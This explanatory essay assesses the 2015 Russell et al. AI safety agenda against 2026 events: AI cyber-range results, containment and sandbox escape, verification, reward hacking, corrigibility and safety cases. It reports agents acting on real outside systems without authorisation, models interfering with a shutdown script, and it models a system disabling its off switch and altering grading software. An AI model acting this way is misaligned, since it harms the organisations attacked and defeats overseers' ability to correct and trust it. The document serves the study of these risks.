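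Two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. The successful models ran experiments on the network's services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its previous ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended or than it might be on a real network. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Most importantly, the network had automated protection but no security staff, who might have noticed an intruder during those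 15 hours.

AISI called the test results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve a model's performance. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reported. But he did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

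### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI made Astra the first model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

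According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. During that test, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that let the attacker run commands on a computer after its browser opened a web page. This evidence comes from OpenAI, but Zero Energy later gave some independent support for the second condition.

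OpenAI judged that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses separate monitoring systems to catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

### AI in real attacks

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. That autumn, the European Commission, the Canadian government and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions suffered attacks that officials linked to AI, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

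There is little public evidence about AI's role in these attacks. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham based his judgement on the "speed and nature" of the attack on the pensions department. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack on its own.

The attackers the NCSC observed were also less inventive than the models in the Zero Energy test. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* summarises the centre's annual review, which found that AI had not enabled any new class of attack but had mainly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the 2015 forecast that attackers would use AI, but is weaker evidence for the suggestion that AI-based attacks might be extremely effective.

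### Containing a faulty system

In the long-term half, Russell and colleagues suggested "containers" for very capable systems if researchers had not solved the problems of validity and control. A container is a restricted environment where a system could do less damage. It might let the system read certain files but give it no internet access. But a system with no outside connections cannot do much useful work. An agent that books flights needs access to a website and a means of payment, and it could misuse both.

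Russell and colleagues thought a container able to hold any AI system might be too difficult to build. They suggested that, in that case, each system and its container could be designed together, to fit the container to that system's strengths and weaknesses. They also recommended tools that detect unusual behaviour and automatically search for ways out of the container.

A container is software, so a model that is good at finding flaws may escape from it. Browsers, for example, run web pages in a container called a sandbox, and Astra's attack in OpenAI's assessment broke out of one. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it described as the first benchmark for systematically testing whether AI agents can escape from containers.

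In 2026, AI developers and AISI reported that agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and now treats unauthorised action by a model as a route to serious harm separate from misuse by people.

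Better training could make containers less necessary, but the evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be correct, since the situations differed, so a developer cannot safely remove a container just because a model behaved well in one kind of test.

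Containment thus went from a "long-term" research topic to a practical problem within eleven years, and anyone who took "long-term" to mean "distant" would have started too late. An agent needs containing once it is skilled enough with computers to do damage and its developers cannot rely on it to stay within its instructions, even if it does not surpass people in most cognitive tasks.

### Whether AI favours defenders

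Russell and colleagues were unsure whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder overall. They wrote that "from a cryptographic perspective" defenders appeared to have the advantage, and that this might be a reason to pursue defensive research wholeheartedly. They did not explain why, but the usual reason in cryptography is that strengthening encryption takes far less effort than breaking it.

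A 128-bit encryption key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A computer 1,000 times faster would reduce this to 11 billion years, but the defender could offset the speedup by adding ten bits to the key, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Using the longer key would take very little extra computation. If AI made everyone's computers faster, defenders would therefore gain more than attackers who had to guess keys.

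However, attackers seldom have to guess keys. The machines in Zero Energy signed or encrypted the traffic between them, but the models still gained control. Encryption protects a message travelling between two computers but does little if an intruder controls one of them.

Outside cryptography, attacking can take less effort than defending, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 100 systems connected to the internet, and each independently has a 99% chance of containing no exploitable flaw, the chance that all 100 are safe is only 37%. The company may once have relied on nobody taking the trouble to look for a flaw, but with AI that search takes little effort.

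Defenders have an advantage in repairs because a software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. A British government project used AI to find hundreds of potential problems in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

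But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. If they need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, a hospital that installs updates after 14 days is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the same hospital is vulnerable for 13 days. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Many cannot, especially those with old equipment that no longer receives updates.

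Developers can also give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best models. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. The head start lasts only until attackers can obtain a comparable model. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest advances as quickly, but Haigh expects some to reach Astra's level during 2027.

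The record so far does not support the most alarming predictions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, noted in June 2026 that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5, which roughly equalled Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. In early November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's later warning about AI-assisted attacks is compatible with this, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have attempted anyway. The warning may also be an early sign that attacks are starting to increase as discoveries have.

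The claim that AI favours defenders therefore holds best for organisations that can act quickly. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets. It also doubts that anyone can keep pace by finding and fixing flaws one at a time, and wants software makers to use designs that rule out whole classes of flaw. Russell and colleagues recommended much the same approach in 2015. Their case for defensive research holds even if attackers are ahead, since the research is then at least as important.

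## Long-term work on robust optimisation

Containment limits the damage when an AI system does something its designers did not want. The other three technical headings in the 2015 agenda cover building a system that does what they want (verification and validity) and correcting one that doesn't (control). All three appear in both the short-term and long-term halves of the agenda because they become harder as systems become more capable.

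The difficulty comes from optimisation, the search for whatever action scores highest by some measure. A system that searches better finds more ways to score highly, including ways that its designers never considered and would have forbidden. Robust optimisation means getting a system that pursues a goal very effectively to stay within what people want. (In operations research, the same term refers to planning for the worst case.)

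### Proofs about systems that learn

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a lift in a ten-storey building, φ might be that the door sensor works, and ψ that the lift never moves with its doors open. The lift can be at any of ten floors, with its doors open or closed, and going up, going down or standing still. These 60 combinations are few enough for an engineer to check that the controller never produces a forbidden one.

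AI systems are harder to verify because their designers only partly know the environment the systems will operate in. Russell and colleagues suggested proving instead that a system acts correctly given the information it has. Such a proof might show that a car brakes whenever its sensors report a pedestrian, but it would not cover pedestrians the sensors miss.

Learning adds another difficulty, because nobody writes the rule that the system follows. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that such a rule is "probably approximately correct". Suppose a program picks a rule from a finite set, H, that fits all of its m training examples. Its designers want the rule to be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. They accept a small probability δ that misleading training examples will cause the guarantee to fail.

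A bad rule, one that is wrong in more than ε of cases, fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is below |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If 1,000 yes-or-no settings determine the rule, |H| is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 693. If δ is one in a million, ln(1/δ) is about 14. An error rate of 0.001 then requires about 707,000 examples, and an error rate of 10⁻⁸ about 71 billion. A car that made one decision a second would make a mistake about every 17 minutes at the higher error rate, and about once in three years of continuous driving at the lower one.

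A modern neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The formula then requires about 11 trillion examples even for an error rate of 0.001. Networks often perform well after far fewer examples, but the formula gives no guarantee below that number.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they barely count as separate examples. If a car learned to drive only in California, the formula gives no guarantee for snow in Oslo, however many examples the car has seen. Russell and colleagues called settings that meet these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic" and the sample sizes "prohibitively large". Ten years later, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science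 of Safe AI* (2025), researchers were still asking which formal guarantees are possible and how to choose between worst-case and statistical ones.

### Systems that verify their successors

A very capable system might modify itself or design its successor, perhaps repeatedly. Russell and colleagues considered verifying such systems a distinctively long-term problem, because it runs into a limit of mathematical logic.

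Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, using a set of axioms and rules called T. It designs a more capable successor that will follow the same policy. The successor will make plans that the original system can't foresee, so the original can't check all of the successor's future actions. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe in T really is safe.

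T cannot provide this guarantee about itself. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a related theorem, that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T can already prove X. If T could prove that sentence for every X, it could therefore prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe.

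The system could give its successor a weaker set of axioms, which T can prove to be reliable. But each generation would have to reason with weaker axioms than the last, and after enough generations the axioms could not be weakened any further. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome the problem, or whether it would affect other equally strong methods of verification.

The obstacle rules out general trust in another system's proofs, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular fact about the successor's code, such as that a filter blocks every message to an unapproved address. Companies already use AI to speed up the development of new models, and they judge the results by testing and monitoring. This avoids the logical problem but doesn't prove that a new model is safe.

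### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Russell and Tegmark returned to verification as co-authors of a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which recommended that powerful systems have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that other people can check. The world model takes the place of φ and the specification that of ψ. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. For an AI system that runs an electricity grid, the specification might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major blackout each year.

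Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone cannot assure us that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The researchers compared AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

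They accepted that tests provide some evidence. If a car drives a million miles without needing its test driver, they wrote, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Being 95% confident would take about three million failure-free miles. They also pointed out that conditions change, for instance if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

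*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only against bugs in the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

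The essay similarly argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter replied that supporters had proposed something much narrower, such as machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This seems far more feasible, since software can compare each order with a list, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen that is not on the list.

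Another supporter, replying to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, agreed with most of its specific points but expected AI to become much better at mathematics. That would make proofs easier to produce without ensuring that the world model is true. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a plan can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is wrong. The critics therefore have the better case against broad guarantees about what AI will do in the world, though the supporters have a good case for narrow guarantees about software and machines.

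Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been moving towards those narrower guarantees. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

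In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. This is close to the verified low-level software that the 2015 agenda recommended. Ammann noted that components from DARPA's HACMS programme had withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs used to grow too quickly with the size of the software, and she hopes AI will change that.

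People can use AI for this without trusting it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a small, trusted program can check a long proof from an unreliable AI. As AI takes over writing proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

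### How a verified system can still fail

Validity concerns those specifications and assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The two kinds of error can also combine, when a requirement is harmless under the expected conditions but harmful under others.

Tests of Anthropic's Claude models provide an example of a false assumption, although no formal proof was involved. The models were practising breaking into computers and were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because a partner had misconfigured the test environment. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), in 3 of 141,006 reviewed runs the models entered the real systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. The same actions would have been acceptable if the test had been isolated, but here they were attacks on real computers.

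The agenda gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with the wrong requirement. Suppose a floor has 100 grams of dirt on it and the robot earns one point for every gram it collects. If it cleans the floor once and stops, it scores 100. If it empties its container onto the floor and starts again every six minutes, it scores 1,000 in an hour, but the floor is no cleaner than if it had cleaned once. Its designers could reward it for a clean floor instead, but then they would have to measure cleanliness. If they used a camera, the robot could push the dirt under the sofa, where the camera can't see it.

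No proof can show that the designers have found the right requirement, because any formal definition of "desirable" would also need checking. At some point a person has to look at the result and judge it. Designers can improve a specification by trying it on many cases, but it may still fail in cases they did not think of.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that both gaps can close when people can fully state what they want and describe the relevant part of the world, but only for the property they have stated. For example, a proof that a circuit adds numbers correctly does not cover the circuit's timing, its power consumption or what it does when a part fails.

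### Goodhart's law

A system that acts across many areas of life needs much broader requirements than a vacuum cleaner does. Russell and colleagues gave the example of including an entire body of law in a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). Translating the law literally was far beyond anyone's ability in 2015, and they thought the result would have been unsatisfactory anyway, because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly and with common sense.

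With reinforcement learning, developers don't have to write down everything they want a system to do, but they still have to choose a reward. For example, a developer might ask an AI system to repair a program and reward it for the number of tests that the grading software records as passed. According to Goodhart's law, such a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

| Plan | Tests recorded as passed | Result for the developer |
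|---|---|---|
| Repair most of the faults | 90 | A better program |
| Recognise the tests and return the expected answers | 100 | A program that still doesn't work |
| Alter the grading software | 1,000 | A broken program and a false record |

A system that can find only a useful plan will carry it out. A more capable system may also find plans that earn more reward but are less useful, and it will choose those. Better optimisation then makes the outcome worse, even though the reward function is the same. For this reason, Russell and colleagues expected sophisticated agents to try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals.

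Developers now call this reward hacking and treat it as a practical problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended checking training tasks for flaws and penalising models that try to exploit them. OpenAI also recommended hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A model penalised for mentioning cheating in its reasoning might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

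A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training. Russell and colleagues wanted research on this kind of problem, especially on how a system's learned versions of human concepts carry over to radically new situations.

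### Learning what people value

A system could try to work out what people value instead of relying on its designers to write it down. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes what a person does and infers which preferences would explain those actions. Russell proposed the approach in 1998, and the agenda suggested it as a possible way to give capable systems human values.

A common version assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. If option A is worth u_A to someone and option B is worth u_B, the probability that they choose A is:

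P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here β describes how reliably the person chooses the better option. If they choose A 73% of the time, β(u_A − u_B) is about 1. They might prefer A by 1 unit and choose fairly carefully (β = 1), or prefer it by 10 units and choose carelessly (β = 0.1). More observations of the same choice would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

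Systematic mistakes are more troublesome. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day might want to smoke or might keep trying and failing to quit, and the purchases look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, the system needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. Owain Evans's work, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, addressed part of this problem by allowing for procrastination and bad planning. People also disagree with one another, and even a perfect account of one person's preferences does not determine what a system should do for two people who want opposite things.

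Most developers instead adopted a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to score outputs in a way that predicts these choices, often using the same formula with β set to 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. OpenAI later used the method to turn models that predict text into assistants such as ChatGPT.

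The method trains a model to do what people approve of, which is not always what they would want if they knew more. In the 2017 research, a simulated hand trained to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A similar problem arises when a model writes a long mathematical argument or a large program, since few people have the time or skill to judge it. Developers can use automated tests for some of this work, but a capable model may learn to exploit them.

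Value learning has therefore done much more to make products useful than to guarantee safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means training a model to act as people intend.

### Handing control to a person

Control is about what people can do after a system has turned out to be wrong. The agenda's short-term example was an automated vehicle handing control back to its driver. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) is approaching roadworks it cannot handle. If the driver has been reading and needs eight seconds to understand the situation, the car travels 240 metres in that time. If its sensors detect the roadworks only 150 metres ahead, the handover comes too late. The car then has to slow down or stop safely by itself, so human control depends partly on what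 the car does when no human responds.

Russell and colleagues also wanted research on which decisions to pass to people. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day and a supervisor can review 100 of them. If she picks them at random, she will see about 1% of the serious mistakes. If software picks out the 100 most suspicious actions for her, she might see 50%.

Both ideas reappear in the training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026. Monitoring software flags suspicious actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

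### The arithmetic of shutdown

A tired driver may take over from a car too slowly, but the car has no incentive to stop the driver. The long-term half of the agenda covers systems that might have an incentive to stop people from taking control. Suppose a system chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. It scores 10 for completing its task and 0 for failing. There is a 0.3 probability that people will shut it down first, and disabling the switch would subtract 1 from its score.

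In a simple example, a system scores 10 points for completing a task, has a 0.3 probability of being shut down first, and loses 1 point if it disables its off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, it completes the task and scores 10 − 1 = 9. It therefore disables the switch, because being shut down would stop it from completing the task. This requires no fear of death or wish to survive. With these scores, the system resists whenever the probability of shutdown is above 0.1. Its designers could make the switch harder to disable, but a more capable system may find an easier way to do it.

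Russell and colleagues described systems that do not resist being shut down, repurposed or altered as "corrigible". One suggestion was to design the utility function so that a system has no reason to avoid shutdown, for instance by giving it the score it would otherwise have earned. The table also includes a system that can provoke its own shutdown by behaving alarmingly, with a penalty of 1 for doing so.

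| Score after shutdown | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch | Provokes shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 |

Compensation of 10 removes the reason to disable the switch. If the designers set it too high, at 12, the system does best by getting itself shut down. If they set it below 10, whether the system disables the switch depends on how much it would lose by doing so. If it would lose 1, any compensation above about 6.7 is enough to stop it, but if it would lose only 0.1, compensation must be above about 9.7. As the system becomes more capable and can disable the switch more easily, the designers therefore need a more accurate estimate of what it expects to earn.

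Even exact compensation only makes the system indifferent to shutdown. If the switch breaks and repairing it would lower the system's score from 10 to 9.9, the system leaves it broken. For the same reason, it would not give up any of its score to give its successor a working switch. It also has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and might leave a dangerous job half finished. Compensation solves the problem in the original example, but the designers would have to find and correct each of these problems separately.

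Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley later modelled a different approach, in which the system is uncertain about what its user wants. Suppose it assigns a plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the system waits and the user blocks the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is 7. The system benefits from the off switch because the user's decision provides information about the plan's value.

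This incentive depends on the user's judgement. If the user makes the wrong decision half the time, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the system does better to go ahead without permission. The incentive also disappears if the system becomes certain what the user wants, even if it is mistaken. The approach therefore gives a system no reason to let people stop it when it has learned the wrong values with great confidence, which is when they would most need to stop it.

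Some subgoals would help with almost any task, including avoiding shutdown and obtaining information, resources and freedom of action. Russell and colleagues suggested goals of limited scope, and asked how a system's attempts to acquire resources would change if it heavily discounted the future. Suppose a system can earn 10 now, or spend ten days gathering resources and then earn 20. If each day of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the 20 is worth about 18 today, so the system gathers the resources. If each day reduces it by 10%, the 20 is worth only about 7, so the system acts now. But at that rate it would also count a harm 30 days away at only about 4% of its size.

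These examples assume a system that compares expected scores and foresees its own shutdown. Today's language models do not fit this description neatly. Developers choose the rewards in training, but they can't read or edit a utility function in the finished model. Even so, the research group Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several models had interfered with a shutdown script while working through a series of mathematics problems. Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in some models, so confusion about what they were supposed to do may explain part of it. Developers now train models to accept correction, and rely on monitoring and containment in case the training fails. They have not adopted the utility functions proposed around 2015.

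### Safety cases

Developers cannot prove that a frontier model is safe, so some researchers have proposed that they argue for its safety in a form that others can criticise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safety case" to mean an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment of a system would be safe enough. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined what it should be based on when engineers apply it to frontier AI. A safety case has the same basic parts as a verification theorem, with a claim in place of ψ and stated assumptions in place of φ, but the argument from assumptions to claim can use test results, statistics and expert judgement as well as proofs.

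On 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments, OpenAI proposed a version for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that such a case would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

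IT之家 reported that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and that each could veto the run. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

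OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, and the strength of a safety case based on them depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model tries to escape, a 1 in 100 chance that the container fails and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitoring misses it. If these events are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 100,000. But the models most likely to try may also be the most skilled. If the container and the monitoring each fail half the time against such a model, the chance rises to 1 in 400, and a safety case that multiplied the original figures would understate the risk by a factor of 250.

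Outsiders could look for such errors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine some of its safety claims. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether they did so in tests or internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI says these assessments complement the safety cases, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

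The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. For now, the company writes the safety case, employs the people who can veto the run and decides what the assessors may see. Those employees could still stop a dangerous run, but an outside regulator would have less to lose by doing so.

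Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two men left open how to enforce this. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, which is why the proposal combines perplexity with other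 tests.

Altman and Brockman also argued that a fully aligned system might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand. This supports the agenda's decision to treat control separately from validity, because users who could no longer supervise such a system would have no way to confirm that its goals were still right.

### What survives of the 2015 proposals

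The agenda's basic vocabulary is still in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the development of safe systems into specifying what people want, validating that specification, designing the system to meet it and verifying that it does. It also repeats the agenda's quotation from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe.

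Some technical proposals suited a kind of AI that developers largely stopped building. Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers would build agents from separate modules, such as one to predict events, one to score outcomes and one to choose actions, so that they could prove properties of each module and combine the results. A large language model is mostly a single trained network without labelled parts like these. Engineers can still verify some of the ordinary software around it, such as the code that restricts which files it can open.

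Tegmark has tried to recover verifiable programs from trained networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote its procedure in Python. Formal verification software then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He called this a toy example. Most requests to a language model, unlike addition, also have no agreed right answer. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this could not replace other work on AI safety.

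The agenda's more theoretical topics have had less influence on how companies build AI. These include proofs about self-modifying systems, decision theory for agents that are part of the environment they reason about, and utility functions that make a system indifferent to shutdown. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, concentrate on training, containment and monitoring. The theory's limited influence may only mean that it is not yet ready to use. The problems it addresses would become more serious if AI systems designed their successors with little human involvement.

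Tegmark still thinks developers should have to provide numerical guarantees. He argued in his talk that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal for companies to sell a drug without them. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, which suggests that developers could not yet meet that standard.

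## The argument for starting long-term research early

In 2015 nobody had built a system that could redesign itself or treat its own off switch as an obstacle, so Russell and colleagues had to explain why anyone should already fund research on one. They did this in two paragraphs at the start of the long-term half of their agenda. They wrote that few people would argue with great confidence that the probability of very capable AI is negligible. In their view, even a small probability justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

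The argument has four premises, and the agenda leaves the second and fourth largely unstated:

1. There is a non-negligible probability that researchers will build AI that surpasses people in most cognitive tasks.
2. If they do so unprepared, the expected loss is very large.
3. The research is cheap.
4. Research done now would remove some of the risk.

Together they amount to a condition:

p × L × r > C

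Here p is the probability that such AI arrives, L is the loss to expect if it arrives and nobody has prepared, r is the share of the risk that the research removes, and C is what the research costs. If p is 1% and L is $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year, the expected loss is $100 billion. If r is 0.1%, the research is worth up to $100 million. The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants cost about $7 million, well below that limit, and would still be worth the cost if p were only 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

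The result depends on r as much as on p. With L fixed at $10 trillion:

| Probability (p) | Share of risk removed (r) | Most that the research is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | $100 million |
| 40% | 0.1% | $4 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | $1 million |
| 1% | 0.001% | $1 million |
| 1% | 0 | Nothing |
| 1% | −0.1% | Minus $100 million |

### What the comparison with home insurance hides

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $300 a year, but the owner may be willing to pay $400 a year for insurance because a fire would ruin her. If the house burns down, she can count on the insurer to pay.

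Unlike insurance, research pays no compensation. If it fails to prevent a disaster, the loss is as large as before and the money spent on research is gone. Research is more like a smoke alarm, which is worth buying only if it prevents enough damage. Over ten years, the same owner can expect to lose $3,000 to fire. A $400 alarm that prevents a fifth of that damage saves her $600, but one that prevents a tenth saves only $300, which is less than it cost. The comparison with insurance leaves out this calculation, and so leaves out r.

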